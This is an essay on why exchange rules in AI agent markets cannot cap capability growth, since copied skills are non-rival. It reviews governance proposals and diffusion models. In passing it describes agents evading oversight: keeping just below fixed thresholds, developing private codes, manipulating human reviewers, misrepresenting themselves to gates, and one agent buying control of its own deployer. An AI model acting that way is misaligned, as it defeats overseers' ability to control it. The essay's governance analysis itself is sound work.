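# Why exchange rules cannot cap capability growth when skills can be copied

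## What makes a skill different from money

Some researchers propose restraining AI agents with exchange rules, which are market rules about which agents may deal with each other, at what price, for what in return, and how often. Societies have long applied such rules to money and goods, which leave one owner when they pass to the next, whereas an agent that passes on a learned skill still has it. Whether exchange rules can limit how capable agents become depends largely on this difference.

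Suppose a software agent that keeps one company's books has worked out a good method for reconciling accounts, which means checking that two records of the same money agree and finding the reason if they don't. Another company's agent pays $500 for the method. The buyer now has $500 less and the seller has $500 more, so their combined money is unchanged. But the seller can still use the method after selling it, so the number of agents that can reconcile accounts this way has risen from one to two.

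Although the sale is invented, the skill is real. *Reconciliation* is a 7.9-kilobyte text file from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. It gives an agent instructions for comparing a ledger with a bank statement and sorting the differences into those that will clear by themselves within days, those that need a correcting entry and those that somebody must investigate. It also includes suggestions for when to involve a human, such as sending an item above $10,000 to a supervisor. One command adds the file to an agent.

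Companies already share such files. Nous Research's *3 Statement Model*, a skill for building linked financial statements in a spreadsheet, lists its author as "Anthropic (adapted by Nous Research)" and has an open-source licence. Nous Research offers it to users of its own agent, Hermes, and Anthropic still has the skill. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of the field, describes skill marketplaces as a development of 2026. In these registries, users list, review and rank skills, and adopt ones that other people wrote.

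### Agents, skills and capability

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. A skill is a learned way of doing a task that an agent can store and reuse. Capability is what the agent can do, given its skills, computing power and tools. An agent that has loaded the reconciliation file but cannot open the bank statements has the skill but lacks the capability.

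Skills come in three forms. A skill may be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It may be stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can add, remove or swap without changing the underlying model, as *Parametric Skills* (2026) explains. Or it may be a skill file, which contains written instructions or code that an agent loads to perform a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes folders of such files, and in December 2025 the company published the format as an open standard so that agents on different platforms could use the same folder. A skill can also change form. *LatentSkill* (2026) presents a system that turns a written skill into an adapter in a single step.

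### Rival and excludable

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) classifies goods by two properties taken from public finance, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one party's use of it prevents use by another, as with the $500, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once, as with the method. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, whether by law, secrecy or technical means such as encryption. A good can be rival, excludable, both or neither.

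| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | a graphics chip | a crowded road without tolls |
| **Non-rival** | a patented design | a published theorem |

Two programs cannot both use the whole of a graphics chip at the same time, and the chip's owner can keep others from using it. On a crowded road, every extra car takes up space that another driver wanted, but nobody turns cars away. Romer's own example is a parking space at a shopping centre, where keeping people out would cost more than the space is worth. Any number of factories could build from a patented design, but the law stops those without a licence. Jones (2019) points out in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, that people who use Pythagoras's theorem leave no less of it for everyone else.

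People tend to confuse rivalry with excludability because most rival goods are also excludable. Money is both, so it belongs in the same cell as the chip. The reconciliation method is non-rival, so it belongs in the bottom row, and its column depends on whether its owner and the law keep others from using it.

In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer wrote that rivalry is about what production makes possible, while excludability depends on a policy choice about rules. In 1990 he had said that excludability depends on technology too, and for software, technical protections probably matter as much as laws. A legislature or marketplace operator can therefore make a skill more or less excludable, but cannot make it rival. An agent that breaks a ban and passes on its reconciliation method still has the method. A regulator could order sellers to delete their own copies, but enforcing the order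 would mean inspecting what each seller still held long after the sale.

### Why knowledge is awkward to sell

Economists knew well before Romer that non-rival goods cause trouble in markets. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competitive markets would produce the right amount of invention, which he treated as the production of information. He observed that information is often very cheap to transmit. Its owner starts with a small monopoly, but without special legal protection cannot simply sell the information on the open market, because any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the monopoly. In the bookkeeping case, the agent that paid $500 for the method could offer it to a third agent for $50, and the original seller would then have to compete with its own customer.

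The owner could use the information instead of selling it. Arrow thought this was wasteful for society and possibly poor business too, since others might make better use of the information.

Legal protection helps, though Arrow doubted that any amount of it could make something as intangible as information fully ownable. Using information productively reveals some of it, and employees carry it to their next firm. It is also hard to separate one item of information sharply from similar ones. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal withstands great heat. The discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but a second inventor who hears of the result and starts testing chemically related metals is also using the discovery. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that knowledge brings to parties who did not produce it or pay its full value. AI models are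 open to a version of this because a developer can train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. Arrow also noted that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay.

Arrow worried about too little invention, which someone hoping to slow AI agents down would welcome. Leaky ownership weakens the reward for producing new skills, but it also spreads existing ones quickly. If every skill leaked immediately, fewer might be developed for sale. How much that matters depends on how far developers rely on selling skills rather than using them or giving them away, as the open-source finance file suggests some are content to do.

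### Romer's replication argument

Romer used non-rivalry in a theory of growth. He defined technology as instructions for combining raw materials and classed it as a non-rival, partially excludable good. It is non-rival because once someone has paid to write the instructions, people can follow them repeatedly at no further cost. It must be at least partly excludable because private firms would otherwise have no reason to pay for writing the instructions.

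His argument starts from a thought experiment about doubling a factory. Write output as F(A, X), where X lists all the rival inputs (buildings, machines, workers) and A stands for the non-rival ones (designs). To double output, a firm can put up a second factory identical to the first and staff it with the same number of equally skilled workers. It does not have to invent the product again, because both factories can work from one design. So for any multiple λ,

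F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Doubling the rival inputs is already enough to double output. If better designs are worth anything at all, then doubling A as well must do more than that, and for any λ greater than 1,

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

Production has increasing returns to scale when doubling every input more than doubles output. Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper has "2 trillion megabytes", evidently a slip for bytes.) With two factories and 200 workers, it makes 4 million megabytes. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on design, it could have had a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. Doubling every input, including design, therefore raises output to 6 million megabytes,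 three times the original figure.

If each rival input earns what its last unit adds to output, those payments use up the firm's whole revenue and leave nothing for the engineers' 10,000 hours. A firm that sells its drives at the cost of making one more therefore loses money. Someone has to charge more than that, which is possible only while others cannot freely use the design. Arrow's account of leaky monopoly and Romer's growth theory together imply that the private production of knowledge depends on exclusion that is never complete.

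The argument also applies fairly well to AI. *AI and the Economy* (2026) notes that AI systems cost a lot to develop and relatively little to replicate. For the bookkeeping agents, X is chips and electricity, and A is the reconciliation file. With twice as much of both chips and electricity, the agents can reconcile twice as many accounts using the same file.

### Human skill and software skill

Romer considered some know-how rival. He contrasted a design, which is non-rival, with the ability to add, which he counted as rival because it is tied to a human body. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once or solve many problems at the same time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. People also have a limited number of years in which to acquire skills, and those skills are lost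 when they die.

Romer wrote in *Human Capital and Knowledge* that human skill consists of neural connections in one particular brain, and that nobody can extract it against the person's will, short of torture. A carpenter who knows how to lay out a right angle with a measuring rod can write the method down, and anyone can copy the page. But a reader then needs education to turn the page back into neural connections. Writing a skill down and learning it from the page are both slow and expensive. Early builders of expert systems (programs meant to capture a specialist's knowledge as written rules) found the writing down much harder than they had imagined.

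Not everyone classifies skills as rival. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015) calls the tennis player Roger Federer's skills non-rival but extremely hard to copy. After years of gruelling practice, Novak Djokovic and Rafael Nadal had acquired enough of them to beat him sometimes, and Federer did not play any worse as a result. The disagreement is mostly about what "skill" means. Any number of players can use Federer's technique, but Federer himself can use it on only one court at a time. Both sides agree that transferring a skill from one person to another takes great effort, and the question to examine for AI agents is how much effort that transfer takes.

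Romer makes two claims about human skill, one about its use and one about its transfer. The first is that using a skill ties up a person and their time, which are scarce. The same is true of software, except that it ties up chips instead of people. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025), which applies Romer's term to what it calls digital labour, overlooks this when it suggests that an AI customer service agent can handle a thousand queries as easily as one. The model is the same in both cases, but a thousand queries take far more computing power than one.

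Weights, adapters and skill files are data, so a skill can leave its holder without slow and costly teaching. The claim about transfer, which says it can't, is the half of the argument that fails. Copying this data costs very little compared with producing it, which is Romer's test for a design, and the copy outlasts the agent that first learned the skill. A skill file is still useful only to an agent competent enough to follow it, and an adapter has to fit the underlying model. But Romer noted that his argument about designs does not depend on whether copying is free or nearly free.

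A software skill is non-rival in a way that a bookkeeper's is not, but the capability it supports still depends on rival resources. A million agents could have copies of the reconciliation file tomorrow, though the supply of chips would limit how many could reconcile accounts at once.

### What a cap could mean

A cap on capability is a level that agents never pass, however long they have. An exchange rule that makes agents reach the same level two years later slows their growth but does not cap it. This definition does not yet specify whose level the cap applies to.

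Suppose that, of two bookkeeping agents running on the same hardware, the seller correctly reconciles 90 accounts an hour and the buyer reconciles 60 before the sale. If the goal is to cap a single agent's level, banning the sale seems to succeed, because the buyer stays at 60, at least until it works out the method itself or gets it from someone else.

If the danger comes from whatever the most capable agent can do, the natural aim is instead to cap the highest level in the population. The ban does not directly affect that level, which was 90 before the sale and would still have been 90 just after it. The sale could raise it later if the buyer combined the purchased method with a trick of its own and reached 95, but the seller might just as well reach 95 unaided. To cap the highest level, a rule would have to hold every agent below a common level, not just one or a few.

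If the worry is instead about dominance, the thing to cap is the gap between agents. The ban then does harm, because the sale would have brought the buyer up to about 90 and closed a gap of 30. Limiting the gap also doesn't limit capability, since all the agents in a market could stay within five accounts an hour of one another while each kept improving without end.

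## Proposals to restrain AI agents through market rules

Whether an exchange rule can cap any of these levels depends on what counts as an exchange rule. Researchers who want to govern agents through markets usually propose other kinds of rules too, and it is easy to mistake the effects of those rules for effects of the market.

### Four kinds of rule

In a dealing, one agent passes something to another, with or without getting something back. An exchange rule allows the dealing, forbids it or attaches a condition such as a tax. It doesn't cover what an agent does between dealings. If a bookkeeping agent works out on its own how to reconcile accounts better, the rule doesn't apply because no dealing has taken place.

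A holding rule limits what an agent may possess or be able to do, regardless of how the agent acquired it. An input rule limits the scarce resources an agent needs to gain or use skills, such as computing power. Isolation closes every channel between an agent, or a group of agents, and the outside world, including those that involve no transaction, such as reading a web page.

| Kind of rule | Example for the bookkeeping agent | What an enforcer has to check |
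|---|---|---|
| Exchange rule | It may buy methods only from registered sellers and pays a 10% tax on each purchase | Its purchases |
| Holding rule | It may not have the ability to move money between accounts, even if it taught itself how | The agent itself |
| Input rule | It may use no more than 50 chip-hours a day | Its use of chips |
| Isolation | It runs on a machine that has no connection to anything else | Everything that could cross the boundary |

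A limit on how much chip time an agent may buy counts here as an input rule because it restricts a rival good that the agent needs, even though buying chip time is also a transaction.

Some proposals also require an agent to pass a test before it may deal. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes basing an agent's economic permissions on audits of how robustly it understands what it is doing, with repeat audits at random. Like a holding rule, this requires somebody to examine the agent. But an agent that fails keeps its skills and loses only its permission to deal, and an agent that passes can still become more capable.

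### The sandbox economy

The proposals take much of their vocabulary from *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). The paper uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents deal with one another. People may build such an economy on purpose, or it may grow as agents spread. The more events in the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other, the more permeable the boundary between them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect that, unless something changes, the sandbox economy will be accidental and highly permeable. No single actor can prevent this, because permeability results from many people's separate choices.

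The main worry behind these proposals is contagion. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs seem to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents dealing at similar speeds could do the same across a wider range of markets. A separate currency for agents would partly insulate everyone else's money from their dealings. Another proposal is to give every user the same amount of this currency, so that their agents can bid on equal terms for computing power, data and tools. Agents would carry credentials that others could verify, and the law might forbid dealings with unregistered agents. Automated systems would monitor the market and freeze suspicious transactions, and human experts would handle the hardest cases.

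Most of these are exchange rules meant to promote stability and fairness, not to cap capability. If anything, the design should raise capability, because it calls for payment to every agent that contributed to a result, which would give agents a reason to refine their methods and specialise. Agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, so, according to the paper, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless".

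### The patchwork hypothesis

Later that year, four of the same authors and Sébastien Krier considered the danger that a market of agents might itself become very capable (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). *Distributional AGI Safety* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a general-purpose system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. Under the paper's patchwork hypothesis, AGI may first appear in a group of narrower agents, none of which has general ability.

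In one example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A coordinates the work, asking agent B to find market news and company filings, agent C to extract the revenue and income figures, and agent D to write and run code that looks for trends. Agent A then combines the results.

The hypothesis rests partly on cost. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often prefer a cheaper specialist that is good enough. The many specialists will then need ways to find and hire one another. General ability might build up gradually as skills accumulate, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. Under this hypothesis, agents may borrow skills directly from each other or buy them in a market.

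The proposal also relied on individual agents having uneven abilities, and that support has weakened. When the paper was written, most models could manage only software tasks that take a person less than about three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument does not depend on that limit on task length.

Under this hypothesis, a cap might also have to cover the capability of the group. Banning the sale of skills would leave the financial group as capable as before, because D can run the analysis for A without handing over its method. Banning A from hiring D would reduce what the group can do, at least until A learned to run the analysis itself or found the method elsewhere.

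### Sorting the measures

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market layer includes small taxes on transactions between agents, modelled on taxes that economists have proposed to calm financial trading. Agents would register for roles such as "data analyst", each with its own permissions. Firewalls would divide the market into sub-markets. If monitoring detected a sudden rise in capability, an automatic response would restrict the agents responsible.

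The table sorts the measures that bear on capability growth, from all four layers.

| Measure in *Distributional AGI Safety* | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| Small taxes on dealings between agents | Exchange |
| Fees for adding information to a shared database | Exchange |
| Verified identity, good reputation, deposits, safety certificates and insurance as conditions for dealing | Exchange |
| Payment only after an automatic check of the work | Exchange |
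| Firewalls between sub-markets | Exchange |
| Circuit breakers that raise charges or slow dealings down | Exchange |
| Roles that determine which tools and data an agent may use | Holding |
| Switching off self-modification tools in an emergency | Holding |
| Resource quotas for agents that cross a capability threshold | Input |
| Charges for heavy use of computing power, and limits on accumulating it | Input |
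| Quarantine for agents that cross a capability threshold | Isolation |
| Sandboxes around the market and around each agent | Isolation, in part |

Some of these measures could be classified differently. The firewalls govern which agents may deal with each other and how easily. They resemble isolation, but agents in different sub-markets could still reach one another through a slow, monitored gateway. A circuit breaker can also escalate to a pause on all non-essential activity, not just dealings between agents. The table leaves out activity logs, alignment training, legal liability and other measures that may make agents safer or easier to investigate but set no limit on growth. Monitoring restricts nothing by itself, but quotas and quarantine rely on the information it provides.

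The measures with the best chance of stopping growth are mostly in the lower half of the table. A jump in an agent's benchmark scores could trigger quarantine or a quota whether the agent bought a skill, copied it or invented it. Switching off self-modification tools also works when no trade has taken place, whereas an exchange rule applies only when agents trade. The paper's account of transaction costs also suggests that market rules are limited. If deploying agents stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general ability emerges later, which the paper calls a delay.

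One of the proposed fees might even speed up the spread of skills. It would apply to agents that fill a shared database with repetitive material, which makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else. An agent would pay a high fee to add text that was 95% redundant and a low fee to add something new and verifiable. This seems a sensible way to keep a database clean, but it also means that a newly discovered method would be among the cheapest things to share.

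The paper acknowledges that the isolation measures are only partial. It describes a "leakage problem" because the market is valuable for its ability to affect the real world, yet "every interaction channel can be seen as a potential vector for capability exfiltration", or a route by which a capability could escape. Human approval of important actions would help, but a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests.

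No single measure is expected to be enough, so the proposal relies on layers whose weaknesses are largely unrelated, so that one layer catches what another misses. The exchange rules do not seem to meet that condition for the spread of skills. A single private copy of a skill file bypasses the tax, the deposit and the firewall together, because the agent receives it outside the market.

*Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing agents across the internet, lists skills alongside computing tokens, financial capital and reputation as resources that an agent society produces and exchanges. An agent keeps a skill after trading it, unlike tokens or capital, so treating skills as just another tradable resource may lead people to expect too much from exchange rules.

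### A simulated market

Some experimental evidence on exchange rules exists, but none of it measures capability. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports simulations of small markets of honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial agents. A program estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful, and the average over accepted interactions is the market's "toxicity".

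Raising the tax on dealings from zero to 30% cut total welfare from about 136 to 72, while toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. Auditing half of all dealings instead of none made almost no difference to toxicity. The paper's more prominent result is that strict governance reduces welfare by 40% and leaves toxicity unchanged, but it compares two markets with different agents and payoffs. The tax experiment varied only the tax, so it is better evidence.

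The agents in these runs mostly followed fixed scripts, so they could not respond to a tax by behaving better. Toxicity fell by 34% in a companion experiment where agents bore the cost of the harm they caused and the standard for accepting a transaction adapted over time. Friction alone therefore looks like a poor way to reduce harm, and exchange rules may work better when agents or markets can adjust to them.

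### Bounded agents and gated economies

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) argues that developers should build systems out of deliberately limited agents instead of making each agent as capable as possible. Some of the proposed limits are hard, such as a fixed computing budget, a restricted set of tools or a ban on outside communication. Others are soft, such as a penalty for having too large an effect on the world. The hard limits are mostly holding rules, input rules and isolation. The paper treats markets as one possible way to coordinate agents that already have limits.

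A bound works only if it restricts something the agent depends on. The paper compares two chess programs, one that looks up each position in a stored table of good moves and one that calculates ahead. Extra computing time during a game helps the second but not the first, which improves only when somebody enlarges its table. Cutting computing time would therefore hurt the calculating program far more. The paper lists as an open problem whether anyone can restrict one part of an agent, such as how far it plans, without the agent compensating with other resources. A copied skill could be one of those resources, since an agent that already has a good method needs less computing power than one that has to find it.

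Hyland and colleagues also don't want to cap the whole system. They see an advantage in limited agents combining to do things that none could do alone, and they suggest that once an agent has solved a problem, the system should store the solution as a reusable skill. They warn that the agent coordinating the others could become the all-powerful system they hoped to avoid, so they want to limit it too.

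*Governing AI Economic Agency* (Donnat, 2026) focuses on the boundary between the human and AI economies, which it describes as a membrane with six gates. These control legal standing, finance, digital services, access to the physical world, scarce resources and the labour market. The resource gate is an input rule because it covers energy and computing power. The finance and labour gates work mostly as exchange rules because they decide whether an agent may open an account, borrow or accept work. Each gate can be open, closed or dependent on the agent. For instance, an agent with wide freedom both to manage other agents and to update itself might face a fixed limit on computing power and need human approval to exceed it.

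Donnat expresses the effect of the gates in a formula. Write *a* for the agent's own configuration and *m* for the state of the gates. Then

A_actual ⊆ A_practicable(a, m) ∩ A_authorised(a, m) ⊆ A_theoretical(a).

The actions the agent tends to take are a subset of those that are both practicable and authorised, which are in turn a subset of those it could take in theory. The gates affect which actions are practicable and which are authorised, but what the agent could do in theory depends only on *a*. An agent that knows how to trade shares cannot do so while the finance gate is closed, but it keeps the skill and can use it if the gate opens.

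Gates can still prevent serious harm. In Donnat's most extreme scenario, an agent creates many sub-agents, earns money through them, borrows against the earnings and buys a majority stake in the company that deployed it. She would prevent this with a gate that restricts credit and share purchases for any agent that can create sub-agents. The gate should work if somebody can enforce it, because the agent has to get loans and shares from someone else. The agent would still have the skills that earned the money. Donnat leaves enforcement as an open problem, partly because agents might misrepresent their own configuration to get through a gate.

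### The case for regulating dealings

The best argument for restraining agents through their dealings with each other is that overseers can see those dealings. Nobody can yet read a large model's internal workings well enough to know in general what it is about to do. Tomašev and colleagues think a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could watch and slow the traffic between agents without understanding each agent's thinking. Hyland and colleagues make a similar case for messages and audit logs, and add that people have long experience of running markets, firms and regulators but very little of steering huge opaque models.

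Suppose the bookkeeping agent requests a customer's medical records from another agent. The request is visible and has nothing to do with reconciling accounts, so the market can block it before any data moves, even if an overseer doesn't know why the agent made it. The log also records which agent made the request. If a single model already had access to both sets of records, there might be no request to block.

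This advantage lasts only while agents use channels that people can monitor and language that people can read. Hyland and colleagues ask how to stop agents from developing compact private codes when communication is costly, and a tax on every message would raise that cost. Agents may also learn where the limits are. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend triggers that change and stay hidden. When Aiersilan and Savitt filled part of a simulated market with agents scripted to behave this way, toxicity was 0.353, against 0.300 in their baseline market.

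Making trades visible also does less to limit capability than to limit harm. A sale record shows that a skill file went from one agent to another, but not how much better the buyer now performs or how many copies the buyer has made since.

### Would capable AIs trade at all?

Market governance has admirers among economics writers. *Séb Krier, continued* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls *Distributional AGI Safety* "some of the most important work of our time". Some critics think the whole economic approach is mistaken, because sufficiently advanced AIs would have no reason to trade.

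These critics argue that people specialise because skills pass slowly from one person to another, and that specialists need prices, contracts and money to coordinate. An AI that had mastered tax law could instead send the relevant weights to another AI, giving it the same skill. The two halves of a person's brain don't trade with each other, and AIs that could share weights freely might be no more separate than that. The critics also point out that the leading general models are the best available at nearly every task, and that specialised models tend to lose their lead when the next general model comes out. They expect one large system to absorb the rest. If they are right, exchange rules would have very little to govern, since a single system can copy skills between its own parts without trading.

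Others reply that even a model with every general skill needs context for a particular job, such as a company's internal documents, its customers' preferences and perhaps its secrets. A model can take in only so much text at once. If the context is stored in its weights instead, new learning can overwrite old, which Hyland and colleagues also give as a reason to train separate specialists. Copied skills also have to be integrated. Programmers can copy software in seconds and then spend weeks making it work with everything else, and they may import a security flaw with it. An AI that accepted another's weights would face similar work, and would need some assurance that the new weights did not serve someone else's interests.

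The critics answer that job-specific context is small and easy to summarise, because people become competent at most jobs within about three years and much of what they learn is general skill that an AI would already have. The disagreement is largely about whether the number of contexts that matter will grow faster than a single model's capacity to learn them. Neither side has offered measurements that would settle it.

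The replies give good reasons to expect separate agents, but weaker reasons to expect that skills will stay scarce. Context is mostly information about particular companies and people, whereas the general method for reconciling accounts already fits in a small text file. Ownership probably matters more than either side allows, because the companies that own agents have their own reasons to keep their agents and data separate. Two rival firms might run bookkeeping agents on the same weights and still refuse to pool their ledgers. Their agents could negotiate over invoices, payment terms and access to data, but neither would need to buy a reconciliation method that both already had.

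## Why trading rules bound money but not skills

The argument that exchange rules cannot cap capability has five premises:

1. An agent that passes on a skill still has it.
2. Copying a skill costs far less than learning it from scratch.
3. Agents that deal with one another usefully pass skills on.
4. An agent that receives a skill can become a source of it for others.
5. Agents also learn outside exchange, through their own practice and experiments.

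If all five conditions hold, rules on the terms and pace of exchange affect how fast agents gain skills but do not limit what skills they can gain.

If an agent can keep improving by its own efforts, no rule about its dealings with others will stop it, so private learning is nearly enough by itself to show that exchange rules cannot cap capability growth. The premises about copying explain why these rules also fail to cap the skills agents get from one another, where one would expect them to work best.

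By definition, the giver of a non-rival skill keeps it. The premise that useful dealings pass skills on is more doubtful, because an agent can sell the result of its work and keep the method to itself, as a hired analyst does. In a market that allowed only such sales, skills would spread no faster than buyers could work them out from the results, though buyers would still benefit from skills they didn't have.

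There is experimental evidence that agents can improve their skills without buying anything from other agents. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents repair their own tools, rewrite their own skill files and record failed changes so as not to repeat them. On one benchmark, the system scored up to 10.2 percentage points higher than an earlier self-improvement system.

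In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested copying directly in groups of five agents that wrote skill files for an instruction-following benchmark. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise one of its files, test one, or leave its library alone. In some groups it could also copy the file another agent had just used. Each agent earned rewards only for its own results.

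Agents running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used about a third fewer tokens on learning when they could copy files. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of computation. When a simple fixed rule decided when to copy, agents used more than three quarters fewer tokens than agents that only revised their own files, and final accuracy stayed within about one percentage point. Part of the saving came from the set-up, because a copied file came with a score while each new revision had to be tested on 100 examples.

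Agents that copied skills also became sources of skills for others. By the last round, 83% of the skills in use in the GPT-OSS groups had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. For the other model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, the figure was 57%.

### The same rule applied to money and to skills

A rule that every exchange must be of equal value keeps every balance fixed. Two agents with $10 each can swap $10 for $10 as often as they like, and each will still have $10.

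Money stays bounded even when agents are free to pay each other, because a payment, like the $500 for the reconciliation method, doesn't change the two parties' total. *Colloquium* (2009), a review of models that treat money much as physicists treat energy, describes this as a conservation law. In a market with $1 million in it, no agent can have more than $1 million, whatever the prices. The total changes only when someone, such as a central bank, adds money, though lending complicates the accounts. An authority that controls both money creation and lending can therefore limit how much money agents accumulate.

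Suppose two agents swap skills under the same rule. One can reconcile accounts, the other can forecast cash flow, and each skill is worth 10 to any agent that has it. After the swap, both agents have both skills. Each has gained 10, so their combined holdings have risen from 20 to 40, even though they followed the equal-value rule exactly.

The 10 here measures how useful the skill is to its holder. The price of a copy would probably fall as more agents had one, and two skills that did much the same job would add up to less than 20. But each agent keeps the skill it copies to the other, so repeated swaps can only add to what agents have. An equal-value rule may be a good way to stop one agent from cheating another, but it doesn't limit the total.

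### How fast one skill spreads

The next example is a market of 1,024 agents in which only one has a certain skill. (This number is illustrative, like the other round numbers in these worked examples.) If every agent that has the skill passes on one copy per round, the number of holders doubles each round and reaches 1,024 after 10 rounds. The table compares this with two more restrictive rules and adds a much larger market.

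| Rule | Rounds for 1,024 agents | Rounds for 1,048,576 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every holder passes on one copy per round | 10 | 20 |
| Every holder passes on one copy per ten rounds | 100 | 200 |
| Only the originator may sell, one copy per round | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Ganesan and Seshadri studied the same problem for computers sharing files in *On Cooperative Content Distribution and the Price of Barter*. Doubling is the fastest possible schedule when each computer can send one copy per round, but it requires coordination so that no holder wastes a round on an agent that already has the skill. The spread is only a little slower if holders choose partners at random, with an expected time of about log₂ n + ln n rounds for n agents. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) proves this result to within a constant, which *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021)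 gives as about 1.18. For 1,024 agents, the expected time is roughly 18 rounds.

If a round is a day, the skill takes ten days, just over three months or almost three years to spread, depending on which rule in the table applies. That difference could matter enormously to someone who needs time to prepare, but every agent ends up with the skill under every rule.

Slowing every holder down multiplies the time by ten whether the market is small or large. Restricting sales to the originator is far more powerful in a large market, because it stops buyers from becoming sources. But it works only if every one of a thousand or a million buyers refrains from passing on something they can copy almost for free. Contracts that ban resale try to ensure this.

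### Where copying stops

If nobody discovers new skills, copying must eventually stop. A skill can reach an agent if the rules let someone who has it pass it to that agent, directly or through a chain of other agents.

An agent's holding never shrinks, because agents keep what they give. It also never includes a skill that has no chain of arrows leading to the agent. Suppose agents use each arrow at least once every T rounds and pass on everything they have. A skill that starts k arrows away then arrives within k × T rounds. So each agent's holding grows until it includes every skill that can reach the agent, and then it stops changing.

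A waiting period or a modest tax makes T larger, which delays the end point without changing it. A rule changes the end point only if it blocks every chain of sales between some pair of agents. Banning sales from agent A to agent C has no lasting effect if A can sell to B and B can sell to C. A tax so high that nobody buys can also break a chain, but it amounts to a ban.

Lucas and Moll (2014), in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, built a similar model of human learning, without markets or prices. People divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from. Anyone who meets a more productive person rises to that person's level, so each person's productivity matches the highest they have ever encountered. Lucas and Moll call knowledge rival in the short run, because finding the right person takes effort and luck, and non-rival in the long run, because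 it is "in no way diminished" when it spreads. Exchange rules act on the short-run part by making the right partner harder to find or more expensive to deal with.

Lucas and Moll also tried a version in which people can learn only from others whose knowledge is similar to their own. A limit like this probably applies to agents, since a weak model may be unable to follow a skill file written for a strong one. Some arrows would then be missing even where the rules permit copying, and weak agents would end up with less than the full union.

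The union limits growth, but the exchange rules don't set that limit. *The Growth Dynamics of Innovation, Diffusion, and the Technology Frontier* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2016) argues that, among firms, growth can't continue forever without new ideas if the technological frontier is finite. Lucas and Moll got endless growth only by assuming that an inexhaustible stock of good ideas already existed to be found. Growth among agents, too, can continue only if somebody keeps discovering new skills.

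### Adding discovery

Suppose a thousand agents each discover one skill a month, and no two discover the same one. An agent working alone has 12 skills after a year. If all the agents share their discoveries immediately, each has 12,000. The table adds two exchange rules, one that delays every copy by six months and one that lets an agent acquire at most ten skills a month from others.

| | Skills per agent after 1 year | After 10 years |
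|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 12 | 120 |
| Immediate pooling | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Pooling with a six-month delay | 6,006 | 114,006 |
| At most ten acquisitions a month | 132 | 1,320 |

None of these paths has a ceiling. The six-month delay always leaves each agent with 5,994 fewer skills than it would have without the delay, which is half the undelayed total after one year and only 5% after ten. The monthly limit has a larger effect because it permanently lowers the growth rate. But the skill count understates what agents gain under that limit, since they would presumably choose the ten most useful skills each month.

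An agent working alone would need a thousand years to reach the 12,000 skills that pooling provides in one year. Over the next decade, that delay is effectively a cap. But it requires ending exchange completely, and it holds only if each agent learns slowly. An agent that could discover a thousand skills a month by itself would reach 12,000 in a year without any exchange.

Some developers already build systems that pool skills. In *SkillClaw* (2026), a program analyzes records from many users' AI assistants, revises a shared set of skills based on what worked and what failed, and sends the updated set to every assistant. An improvement that starts with one user's request can then help all the other users.

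But pooling may not multiply discoveries by as much as the example suggests, because agents that can copy may stop searching. Jha and colleagues traced each skill in their experiment back to the first revision it descended from. Five agents working alone ended with about five separate lines of descent. When agents could copy, the GPT-OSS groups ended with one on average, and the GLM groups with 2.3. Groups that copied scored 0.14 percentage points higher with GPT-OSS and 0.98 higher with GLM than groups of solo agents that had spent the same number of tokens, but neither difference was statistically significant.

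In the extreme case of the thousand-agent example, one agent would keep searching and the other 999 would only copy it. The pool would gain one skill a month, so every agent would have 12 after a year, the same number it would have learned alone. A rule that slowed copying might then leave the agents with more skills between them.

I would not expect so little benefit everywhere, and the experiment was not designed to show it.

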